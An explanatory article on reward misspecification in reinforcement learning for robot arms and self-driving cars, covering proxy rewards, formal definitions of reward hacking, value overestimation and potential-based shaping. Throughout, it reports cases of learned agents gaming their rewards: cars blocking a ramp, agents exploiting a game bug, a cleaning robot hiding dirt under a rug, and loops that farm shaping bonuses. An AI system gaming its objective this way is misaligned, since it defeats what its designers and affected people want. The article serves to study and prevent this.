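# Reward misspecification and learned reward models in reinforcement learning for robotics and driving

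## What is a reward function, and what does it mean to get one wrong?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. After each action, or at the end of each attempt, the program receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that collects more of it. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. People write the rule by hand or train a second program to supply it, and in both cases it is meant to represent what they want the machine to do. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward function and what people want that changes which behaviour scores best.

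Reinforcement learning has become more important in robotics because engineers have changed how they train robots. Many recent controllers are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They first learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. Reinforcement learning is a second stage, which both *Z-1* (2026) and *ROVE* (2026) present as a way to get past the limits of imitation. In *Qwen-VLA* (2026), this stage ran in a simulator with only a yes-or-no reward for success, and it raised the success rate on a separate test with moving objects from 25.7% to 26.6%. This small gain, like any of its kind, depends on what the simulator counts as success. Reinforcement learning has an older record in driving, where *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the reward functions of 19 publications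 that applied it to cars.

### A robot arm and a drawer

For example, a robot arm might be told to open the top drawer of a cabinet. The state is the situation at a given moment, which here means the angles of the arm's joints, the position of the gripper, and how far the drawer is open. An action is a small movement, and the arm might make ten of them a second. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action or into probabilities over actions. The designer might give a reward of 1 at the moment the drawer is 20 centimetres open and 0 at every other step.

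One attempt from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward after the first step. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the quicker success scores higher.

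The action that earns the most reward now may not lead to the highest return. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a drone that serves as a flying base station for mobile phones. Hovering over a crowd earns the most reward now, but if its battery is low, the drone may earn more over the whole mission by leaving to recharge. The learner therefore needs to predict return. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. With the gripper closed on the handle, pulling should have a higher Q-value than letting go. The learner's predictions of these quantities are called value estimates, and a greedy policy picks the action with the highest estimate. Because the estimates take later rewards into account, an error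 in the reward can affect movements made long before the reward arrives.

A reward formula does not fully define a task. Knox and colleagues also count the termination conditions, the discount factor and the duration of a time step as parts of the problem specification. The drawer example shows how much the discount factor can matter. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.001 for every step in which the motors run, and opening the drawer takes 100 steps. With γ = 0.99, success is worth 0.37 at the start and the total motor penalty is 0.06, so opening the drawer is worthwhile. Lowering γ to 0.95 reduces these values to 0.006 and 0.02, so the best policy is to stand still even though the reward formula is the same.

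Termination conditions, the rules for when an episode ends, can do the same damage. Suppose there is no discount and the arm loses 1 point per second until the episode ends, which happens when the drawer is open or when the arm hits the cabinet and trips a safety stop. Opening the drawer carefully in eight seconds then returns −8, which is worse than the −1 for a collision after one second. Termination conditions can also unintentionally reveal information about the task. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) set out to train simulated robots on human judgements alone, but ending an episode whenever the robot fell over gave the learner information about the task. The experimenters therefore replaced that rule with a penalty, which the learner had to discover for itself.

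### True reward and proxy reward

Besides having the drawer open 20 centimetres, the cabinet's owner wants the cups inside to stay upright, the handle to stay on, and the arm to stop if a child reaches in. The true reward would express everything that the designers and others affected want, but usually nobody has it as a formula. The learner instead optimises a proxy reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) formally makes the same distinction between a designer's preferences and the signal the learning agent receives, which is meant to reflect them.

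The true reward is even harder to define for a car. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) write in *Correlated Proxies* that it would have to cover factors including arrival time, passenger comfort and compliance with traffic law. Many of these factors are hard to measure, and all of them must be weighed against one another. Knox and colleagues add fuel, wear on the vehicle, and the interests of pedestrians, cyclists and residents, and they point out that the right weights may differ by region or manufacturer.

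Some differences between proxy and true reward are harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, leaves the ranking of policies as it was. And a robot that fails at its task may have a perfectly good reward. Murphy separates the misspecified reward from the correct one that is hard to optimise, and the yes-or-no drawer reward belongs with the latter: an arm that moves at random may never pull the handle, in which case it collects nothing but zeros and has nothing to learn from. (Designers often respond with reward shaping, extra reward for behaviour thought to lead to success, which can bring in errors of its own.)

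One can tell a wrong reward from a weak learner by comparing the learned policy with a human demonstration. A person steers the robot arm through the task once, successfully, and the demonstration and the policy are each scored on the proxy reward and on the best available measure of the true reward. If the demonstration earns the higher proxy return, the search is at fault, because the learner Missed behaviour that its own reward ranks higher. If the policy scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true measure, the reward is at fault. The first result doesn't show that the reward is correct, since a stronger learner may later find a flaw in it.

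The weak point of this test is the true measure, which in practice means people watching the attempts or counting successes by hand. Knox and colleagues looked for research on how to grade a reward function against the interests of the people it affects and found none. As far as they could tell, the common practice was to train a policy, look at what it did and consider how the reward might have caused it.

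### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

In simulation, an experimenter can write down the true reward, train the agent on a proxy, and use the true reward only for scoring. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this with nine proxies in four settings: road traffic, epidemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They sorted the errors in the proxies into three kinds.

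In "misweighting", the reward includes the right terms but gives them the wrong relative weights. Suppose the true reward for traffic favors short commutes and gentle acceleration, which reduces carbon emissions. A proxy that penalizes acceleration too little leads to more emissions than intended. In the drawer example, a misweighted reward gives too much weight to speed and too little to the strain on the handle.

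A reward function uses the wrong concept when it measures a different quantity from the one that matters. Pan and colleagues call this error "ontological". In their best-known example, cars merge onto a highway from a ramp. The true reward depends on average commute time, but the proxy uses average speed, which sounds equivalent. Policies with small networks merged, slowing the highway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway kept their speed, but the average commute got much longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

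A proxy has the wrong scope when it measures the right quantity over too small a region of space or time. A city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. A camera pointed only at the drawer will not record the arm knocking a vase off the top of the cabinet.

Five of the nine proxies led to a drop in true reward: one of the four with wrong weights, three of the four with a wrong concept, and the only one with wrong scope. Nine cases are too few to rank the three kinds of error by danger, and the count also depends on what the experimenter varies. One Atari proxy with wrong weights is counted as harmless here, but Pan and colleagues also report that longer training on an Atari proxy of this type eventually lowered the true reward.

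### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while the true reward stagnates or falls. The car parked on the ramp is one example. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from research, gives another: a cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter could push things under tables and into the wrong cabinets. The collection distinguishes reward hacking from cases in which a learner breaks a constraint that the developers took for granted in the environment. Some of the Atari agents in Pan's experiments broke such a constraint. They were rewarded for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and they found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

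The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under reward function R₁, and J₂(π) for its expected return under R₂. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

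A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of policy improves results under one and worsens them under the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable, and a policy change that increases the proxy reward can never decrease the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. The robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but no plan that scores higher on the proxy has a lower true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that rewards all three rooms equally is unhackable if the true rewards are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen. If the kitchen's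 true reward is 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the kitchen alone has a higher true reward than cleaning the other two rooms but scores lower on the proxy.

These safe cases depend on a short list of possible plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a policy may mix its actions in any proportion, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because expected return is the sum, over every combination of state and action, of the reward multiplied by the (discounted) number of times the policy visits that combination. Outside those two exceptions, rewards that weigh the visits differently must disagree about some pair of policies, and free mixing ensures that both policies are available.

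Under this definition, nearly every real proxy counts as hackable. The definition is also symmetric, so a policy with low proxy return and high true return counts against the proxy even if training would never find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable pair of reward functions need not lead to hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues start from the observation that designers pick proxies by imagining ordinary behaviour and choosing a measure that correlates with success there. They fix a base policy, such as a model of human driving, and require the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that this policy visits. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields a policy with less true reward than the base policy. The correlation requirement excludes a proxy that is just the negative of the true reward.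 A policy that improves only slightly on the base policy's true reward does not count as a hack. The drawback is that whether a policy counts as a hack depends on the choice of base policy.

Because of the same dependence, a good correlation at the design stage gives only limited assurance. In a traffic simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues found that higher average speed correlated with shorter commutes under human-like driving, but that this no longer held once a learner optimised for speed. Pan and colleagues measured correlations on runs of their own policies and found that most were positive, including in cases where hacking occurred.

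Economists would recognise this pattern as Goodhart's law. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a regularity in past data tends to break down when policymakers use it for control. In its popular form, the law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people adopt it as a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) predicts that optimising a proxy reward improves the true objective until the correlation between them fails, and then makes it worse. The paper finds this effect with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of rewards. If the proxy for opening the drawer is the distance the handle has moved, early gains on the proxy are real gains, because the handle moves only when the drawer does. A policy that keeps learning to pull harder may eventually break the handle off, which increases the proxy while the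 drawer stays shut.

### Where rewards come from

The simplest way to create a reward function is to write a formula by hand. Even experts commonly do this by trial and error, according to *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026). A benchmark's score or success check can also serve directly as the reward, as the simulator's did for Qwen-VLA. Other rewards are based on input from people, who may label attempts as successes or failures, say which of two recorded attempts they prefer, or demonstrate the task so that software can infer a reward.

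Engineers usually use labels or preferences to train a reward model, a network that predicts reward from states, images or video. Murphy describes an early example, MineCLIP, which its developers trained for the video game Minecraft on a large collection of videos with accompanying text. MineCLIP compares a goal in plain words, such as shearing a sheep, with the last few frames of play, because a single frame often doesn't show whether the player has met the goal. A reward model for the drawer would compare camera footage with the words "open the drawer" in much the same way.

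Mistakes are easier to find in a handwritten reward function than in a learned one. Anyone who reads a handwritten formula for the drawer can notice that it leaves out the cups, but a reward model has no list of terms to read. Laidlaw and colleagues also note that learned rewards often fail to generalise beyond the behaviour in their training data. If every recorded arm pulled the drawer by its handle, the model's score for an arm that prises it open from the side is unreliable.

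## How does an error in the reward reach the robot's actions?

A trained robot usually acts without computing its reward. During training, rewards feed into value estimates, and the policy shifts towards the actions with the highest estimates. The reward itself may be wrong, or the learner may predict future return wrongly even though the reward is right. These two errors can produce the same behaviour but need different remedies.

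### From a single step to a whole path

Write r(s, a) for the true reward of taking action a in state s, and r̂(s, a) for the proxy reward. The reward error is the difference between them:

e(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − r(s, a).

Suppose a policy π takes a robot arm through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with actions a₀, a₁, a₂. Its proxy return is r̂(s₀, a₀) + γr̂(s₁, a₁) + γ²r̂(s₂, a₂) + … Replacing each r̂ with r + e splits this sum into the true return and a second sum that contains only errors:

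e(s₀, a₀) + γe(s₁, a₁) + γ²e(s₂, a₂) + …

The same policy can produce different paths, so the last step is to average over them. If J(π) is the expected true return, Ĵ(π) the expected proxy return and B(π) the expected discounted sum of errors, then

Ĵ(π) = J(π) + B(π).

This equation is exact, and it shows when an error changes the robot's behaviour. A policy π′ with a lower true return than π scores higher on the proxy if B(π′) − B(π) is larger than J(π) − J(π′), that is, if the accumulated errors favour π′ by more than the true rewards favour π. An error's effect on this comparison depends on how often each policy meets it as well as on its size, so a tiny error that one policy meets at every step can have a large effect, while a huge error in a state that neither policy reaches has none.

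Most learners don't add up whole paths. Q-learning, a widely used method, adjusts its estimate Q(s, a) after every step, moving it towards the target

r̂(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Because the target contains another estimate, engineers call this bootstrapping. It carries a reward error backwards in time. Suppose a reflection on the cabinet triggers a false reward of 0.5 when the arm reaches a certain position, and the arm can earn nothing elsewhere. The estimate for the movement into that position rises to 0.5. On later attempts, the estimate for the movement before it rises too, and then the one before that. With γ = 0.99, the estimate twenty steps earlier ends up at 0.5 × 0.99²⁰, or about 0.41. An arm that makes ten movements a second will therefore start to turn towards the reflection two seconds before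 any reward arrives.

### How much return can be lost

If the reward error is at most ε in either direction, the accumulated error B(π) is within ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ) of zero for every policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give this as the reward part of the simulation lemma, a standard result that bounds the error in a policy's value when it is predicted with an imperfect model. They also analyze the case where a learner picks the best policy according to such a model. When only the reward has errors, the argument takes three steps. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the proxy.

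- J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + ε/(1 − γ), because the proxy can underrate π* by at most this much.
- Ĵ(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π̂), because no policy beats π̂ on the proxy.
- Ĵ(π̂) ≤ J(π̂) + ε/(1 − γ), because the proxy can overrate π̂ by at most this much.

Together these give

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is 2. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, no policy can lose more than 1, so the bound rules nothing out even though every reward is accurate to within 0.01. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, the designer would have to keep every error under 0.0005, which is a demanding standard for a network that scores camera images.

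The actual loss is usually much smaller than the bound, because positive and negative errors partly cancel along a path. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) tested a related bound on 525 small simulated control problems. That bound limits the error in a single policy's estimated value, and it adds a term for errors in predicted motion to the reward term ε/(1 − γ). It held in every case. In the median case it was about 65 times larger than the actual error, but in the worst cases the error came within about 0.1% of the bound.

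In Lobel and Parr's worst case, a state leads back to itself, and the model's reward is wrong by ε in the same direction on every visit, so the errors never cancel.

The bound also depends on ε being small. Laidlaw and colleagues found that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, so ε cannot be small.

### A loop that pays

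Repetition does the most damage when the robot can choose it. Suppose a mobile robot stands next to its goal. Finishing earns 1 and ends the episode. The designer wanted to encourage movement, so the reward function also pays 0.1 for every step the robot spends driving in a circle. Circling has no true value, which makes the error 0.1 per step. A robot that circles forever collects

0.1 + 0.1γ + 0.1γ² + … = 0.1/(1 − γ).

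At γ = 0.9, the return from circling is 1, the same as from finishing now. At γ = 0.99, it is 10, ten times the return from finishing now, so the greedy policy never finishes.

More generally, an endless loop has a higher discounted return than an immediate reward of 1 if it gives more than 1 − γ per step. A designer who raises γ from 0.9 to 0.99 to give distant rewards more weight also lowers this threshold from 0.1 to 0.01, so a smaller reward error can make the robot prefer the loop.

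A time limit reduces the incentive to circle but may not remove it. If the episode stops after 50 steps, circling throughout is worth 3.95 at γ = 0.99, while circling for 49 steps and finishing on the last one is worth 4.50. An evaluator who only counts successes would give a robot that finishes on the last step a perfect score. Finishing at once beats circling to the end only if the limit is ten steps or fewer, and even then, circling first and finishing on the last step earns the highest proxy return.

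### When the reward is right and the estimate is wrong

Value estimates can mislead a robot even if its reward function is perfect. Early in training, all estimates are rough, and the maximum in the Q-learning target tends to pick one that is too high. Suppose a state has ten actions, each truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.54, even though each estimate is right on average, so the learner predicts a positive return from a state that is worth 0.

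van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, showed that inaccuracy of any origin can have this effect, whether it comes from chance events, from too little data or from a network that fits the values badly. They considered a state in which all m actions have the same true value and the errors cancel exactly. If C is the average squared error, the highest estimate still exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and C = 1, that is a third. The typical excess is larger and generally grows with the number of actions.

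Bootstrapping then spreads the excess to earlier states. At γ = 0.99, the 1.54 in the example adds about 1.52 to the target for the action that led to this state. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the same effect on the estimates of earlier states. In practice the excess varies from state to state, so the learner misjudges which states are worth reaching. If every estimate rose by the same amount, the ranking of actions would not change and the policy would be no worse.

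Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how much overestimation matters in DQN, a Q-learning program that plays Atari games from screen images. They compared its predictions with the discounted returns that its best policies earned. The predictions were consistently too high, and in two games with extreme overestimation, scores dropped when the overestimation began. Their modified program used one set of network weights to choose the action in the target and another to estimate its value, so an error that made an action look attractive no longer automatically inflated its estimated value. Its predictions were more accurate, and learning was much more stable. Both programs received the same rewards, so the difference can't have come from the reward function.

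### Actions that the recordings do not contain

Trial and error is dangerous with a real car and slow with a robot, so engineers often use offline reinforcement learning, in which the program learns from a fixed set of recordings. Learning only from recordings makes errors in the value estimates much harder to correct.

Suppose the recordings show arms pulling a drawer by its handle but never twisting the handle. The network still produces a Q-value for twisting, and with no data to correct it, that value may be far too high. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) named this extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. It arises when the data contain nothing similar to an action the policy selects. It can also arise when there are too few relevant data to show how the environment responds, or when training gives most weight to situations the new policy rarely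 encounters.

They demonstrated the problem on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In each of three experiments, one program gathered data and a second learned from it without controlling the robot. Both used DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous movements.

- In the first experiment, the data came from a million steps of training with a lot of random variation added to the movements, to cover many situations. The second program's value estimates were highly unstable and its performance suffered.
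- In the second, both programs trained at the same time on identical data. The one that never controlled the robot did much worse in every trial.
- In the third, a fully trained program supplied a million steps of expert behaviour. The second program soon chose actions that the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

All the experiments used the simulator's original reward function, so a wrong reward does not explain these failures. The second experiment is the most informative because both programs had the same algorithm and the same data. The program in control could try an action it had overrated, receive a lower reward than it had predicted, and reduce its estimate. The other program could correct an overrated action only if the program in control also tried it.

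In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) write the error in a value estimate as a recursion. Part of the error comes from differences between the recordings and the real environment, and between the learned policy and the best one. The rest is the discounted error at the next state, which passes back to earlier states just as a reward error does. According to *SMAC* (2026), an overrated action also raises the target for the action before it, and the inflated estimates then lead the policy to choose more overrated actions. To limit this, offline methods commonly keep the policy close to the recorded actions or use deliberately low estimates for unfamiliar ones.

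### What more data can and cannot correct

More experience tends to shrink errors in the value estimate. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a line-fitting exercise. As they added observations, the fitted line moved closer to the true one and its uncertainty band narrowed. In the drawer example, a few recordings of an arm twisting the handle to no effect would lower the inflated Q-value.

More practice does not correct a reward error. The circling robot receives the false reward of 0.1 every time it circles, so more practice only strengthens its prediction that circling earns reward.

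Timor and colleagues make this contrast precise for REINFORCE, a method that changes the policy directly, without value estimates. It runs K attempts and makes the actions that preceded high returns more likely. Random reward noise that averages to zero leaves the expected direction of this change correct. A systematic reward error does not. The expected squared distance between the computed direction and the correct one is then

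V/K + ‖∇B(π)‖²,

where V is the variance from a single attempt and ∇B(π) is the direction in which a change of policy raises the accumulated error fastest. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 divides the first term by 100 and leaves the second as it was. With enough attempts, the learner follows the wrong direction very accurately.

More examples of the correct reward can improve a learned reward model. In a synthetic control problem, Timor and colleagues found that ten times as many reward examples cut the reward model's squared error about ninefold, while ten times as many movement examples cut the squared error in predicted motion by only about a fifth. But the reward examples came from the true reward function, which a robotics team doesn't have. If the people labeling videos can't tell from the camera angle whether a drawer is open, another thousand labels will contain the same mistakes.

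### Softer forms of greediness

When there are only a few possible actions, Q-learning greedily picks the one with the highest estimated Q-value. A robot arm's movements vary continuously, so a program can't compare them all. Actor-critic methods, such as the DDPG program in the Hopper experiments, use two networks. The critic estimates Q-values, and the actor, which is the policy, is adjusted in small steps to raise the critic's estimate. If the critic's estimate is too high for a certain kind of movement, these adjustments push the policy toward that movement. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) found that overestimation persists even with these gradual updates, and that the accumulated error can give arbitrarily bad states a high value.

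Best-of-N selection is another substitute for the exact maximum. A fixed policy proposes N actions, a scoring program rates them, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score. *VGAS* (2026) describes such sampling as a common way to handle continuous actions. N controls how greedy the robot is. At N = 1 the robot follows the original policy, and a very large N approximates a full search over the actions that policy might propose.

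With a larger N, the highest score also tends to overstate the candidate's quality by more. If all candidates are equally good and their scores have normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1, the highest score is too high by 1.16 on average with 5 candidates and by 2.25 with 50. If the candidates differ greatly in quality and the errors are small, most of the increase in the highest score is real improvement. Which effect is larger in a given system has to be measured.

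Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking …*, tested this in simulation on 60 robot tasks with safety rules, such as keeping clear of obstacles and human hands. The scoring program ran each candidate action in a physics simulator for five control steps, then rated its safety and progress on the task. The researchers introduced errors only into this simulator, either by adding random shifts, typically about 10 centimetres, to the predicted positions of objects or by making the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly. They then rescored each chosen action in an accurate simulator.

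In a frying-pan task with shifted object positions, increasing the number of candidate actions from 5 to 75 raised the predicted score of the chosen actions from 0.12 to 0.20, but their accurate score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot completed the task in one of ten attempts with 5 candidates and in none with 75. With accurate scoring, it completed the task in 100% of attempts. In a group of tasks near human hands, with a simulated arm that responded too strongly, increasing the number of candidates from 30 to 75 lowered safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised the share of attempts with a safety violation from 10% to 18%.

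Khattar and colleagues selected these cases because they show the effect clearly. Over all 60 tasks and all three types of error, 75 candidates still did better than one. Safe completion rose from 43.8% to 47.0%, and the share of attempts with a violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. With accurate scoring, the figures would have been 49.8% and 4.5%. The flawed scores therefore produced about half the gain in safe completion that accurate scores would have, but only about a fifth of the reduction in violations.

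Using the same flawed predictions to discard every candidate with a predicted violation did not solve the problem. The number of actually unsafe decisions still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Choosing less greedily helped somewhat. With 75 candidates and an arm that responded too weakly in the simulator, a random draw that favoured high scores reached 53.0% safe completion, compared with 48.7% for always taking the top score. A draw that depended only weakly on the scores lost most of their benefit.

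The losses can be larger when the reward is learned from human preferences. According to Khattar and colleagues, Bakshi and Bose (2026) found in *Goodhart in the Planner* that planning by sampling with such rewards could cut the true return by up to 76%. Best-of-N selection with such a reward could do worse than taking a single action.

### Stronger learners and the blocked ramp

If search finds errors in the reward, a better learner may find more of them. Pan and colleagues tested this in the experiments that included the highway ramp. They kept the flawed proxy and varied the learner's capability by changing its network size, the precision of its actions, the noise in its observations and its training time. More capable learners often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than weaker ones.

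Average speed favours the blocked ramp because few cars wait there. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 cars travel on the highway at 25 metres per second and two wait on the ramp. The average speed is 23.4 metres per second if the two keep waiting, but 22 if they merge and everyone slows to that speed. The smaller networks merged, so they did not find the higher-scoring behaviour.

Laidlaw and colleagues later ran a version of the same experiment in a simulator where a few self-driving cars share the road with many human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, so values closer to zero are better. When the self-driving cars followed a common model of human driving, the true reward was −2.28 (in thousands). After training on average speed, it was −57.38, about 25 times worse. These figures are medians over five training runs. Training on the true reward instead brought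 it to −0.93, better than the human model. The learner could therefore improve traffic, and changing its reward was enough to make it cause a traffic jam instead.

This experiment compares reward functions but does not vary network size, so the evidence that greater capability makes the problem worse comes from Pan and colleagues. They also found that in some cases the behaviour shifted abruptly once capability passed a threshold, and the true reward fell sharply. They call these shifts phase transitions.

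The loop example suggests one way this can happen. As γ rises past 0.9, the proxy value of circling grows smoothly, but the best policy under the proxy switches abruptly from finishing to never finishing, and the true return drops from 1 to 0. A larger network may show a similar drop when it first becomes able to carry out a strategy that the proxy already overrates. Tests on smaller networks would give little warning, since their true reward may still be rising with size.

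## When does a wrong reward still produce the right behaviour?

An error in the reward changes the best policy only if it favours some policies over others. If the accumulated error B(π) is the same for every policy, their ranking does not change, however large the error. Offline learning can also tolerate some errors that favour the wrong policy, if the learner has little chance of adopting that policy from the recorded data.

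### Potential-based shaping

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is harmless, since it scales every return alike. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified another harmless change, potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a function φ, the potential, which assigns a number to each state. Usually it is a rough measure of how close the state is to success. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

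F(s, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s).

Over a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

The term γφ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to γ²φ(s₂) and to every later term except the last. This "telescoping" sum therefore shrinks to

γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀).

If the potential is zero in every state where an episode can end, the total is −φ(s₀). A policy can't influence the state it starts in, so B(π) is the same for every policy.

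The proof works for any φ, including a bad one. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to take potentials from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. The ranking of policies stays the same even if the model's potentials are wrong or change during training. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change the best policy.

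### A progress bonus on a short path

Suppose a drawer has three positions (closed, half open and open) and a robot arm moves it by one position per step. Opening it fully earns 1 and ends the episode. To speed up learning, the designer adds 0.5 whenever the drawer opens by one position, and nothing when it closes. With γ = 0.99, opening the drawer fully in two steps is worth 0.5 + 0.99 × 1.5, or about 1.99. But the arm can also pull the drawer half open and push it shut repeatedly. This earns 0.5 on every second step, which adds up to 0.5/(1 − 0.99²), or about 25, so the best policy under this reward never fully opens the drawer.

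Suppose the designer uses progress as a potential instead, with φ = 0.5 for half open and 0 for the other two positions (the open drawer gets 0 because the episode ends there). Pulling the drawer half open earns 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. Pushing it shut earns −0.5, which is −0.495 after one step of discounting, so the round trip earns zero. Opening the drawer in two steps earns 0.495 + 0.99 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.99, the same as without shaping.

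Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that were not potential-based. In one, a program learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal could collect its bonus repeatedly by riding in circles. A bonus given only once can't be collected endlessly, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that it can still change which path scores best.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested both forms of shaping in small simulated mazes, where an agent that sees only nearby squares must find the gap in a wall or a line of lava. One form gave a bonus for progress and no penalty for retreat. They calculated that under this form, going back and forth between two squares was worth about 2.0, the same order of magnitude as reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task.

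### What the guarantee leaves out

Shaping can make training worse even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. In the lava maze, one potential was the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal. Because lava ends the episode, its potential had to be zero, which is higher than that of any square nearby. Halfway along the path, stepping into lava therefore earned about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about +0.12. These rewards still cancel over a whole episode, so dying is never the best choice. But early in training, agents with this potential died in lava more than twice as often as agents without shaping, and they learned no faster. A potential based on the shortest open path did speed up learning. Extra deaths in a simulator only waste time, but a real car can't be allowed to learn this way.

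Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given shaping rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial Q-values include the potential. A bad potential therefore acts like a bad initial guess, which experience can correct.

Time limits weaken the guarantee because they can stop an episode in a state whose potential isn't zero. This leaves a term, γᵀφ(s_T), that depends on where the robot is when the episode stops. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies this term as the one that can change the best policy. With γ = 0.99, discounting reduces the term to about 4% of the final state's potential after the 324 steps that Khabibullaev and Dandekar allowed, but only to 82% after 20 steps.

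Potential-based shaping also preserves any mistakes in the reward it is added to. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated robot that could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. The proxy reward came from a sensor that counted squares without visible dirt, and potential-based shaping guided the robot towards dirt and the bin. The final policy scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor, but its true reward was 0 because it hid two patches of dirt under the rug and delivered none to the bin.

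In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained policies on real robots using a reward model's estimate of progress as a potential. They argue that rewarding the estimates directly could lead a policy to prefer high scores partway through a task over finishing it. After the reward model had adapted to a new task from one demonstration, a policy's success rate rose from near zero to 95% in about 150 trials, or an hour of practice.

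### Constant rewards and early endings

If every episode lasts exactly T steps, adding a constant c to each reward adds c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) to every return, so the best policy stays the same. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) found that such shifts still affect exploration, because they act like a change in the initial value estimates.

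When episodes can end early, their length depends on the policy, and so does the sum of the constants. Suppose the arm needs 100 steps to open the drawer, a collision can end the episode after 10, and the time limit is 500. Without discounting, a constant of 0.02 in either direction is enough to change the best outcome:

| Outcome | Steps | Original return | With −0.02 per step | With +0.02 per step |
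|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer open | 100 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Collision | 10 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Standing still | 500 | 0 | −10 | 10 |

The negative constant again makes crashing the best outcome, while the positive one makes standing still the best. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives a more general rule based on the loops a policy could repeat. The optimal policy never ends the episode if at least one loop has a positive return, and always ends it if every loop has a negative return.

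*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) observed both effects in learned rewards. When all rewards were positive, agents failed in every environment, always running into the time limit. All-negative rewards worked well where finishing the task was the only way to end an episode. In an environment with other ways to end, they produced shorter episodes but fewer successes. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found a similar problem in pendulum balancing, where negative rewards made it locally optimal to let the pendulum tip far enough to end the episode.

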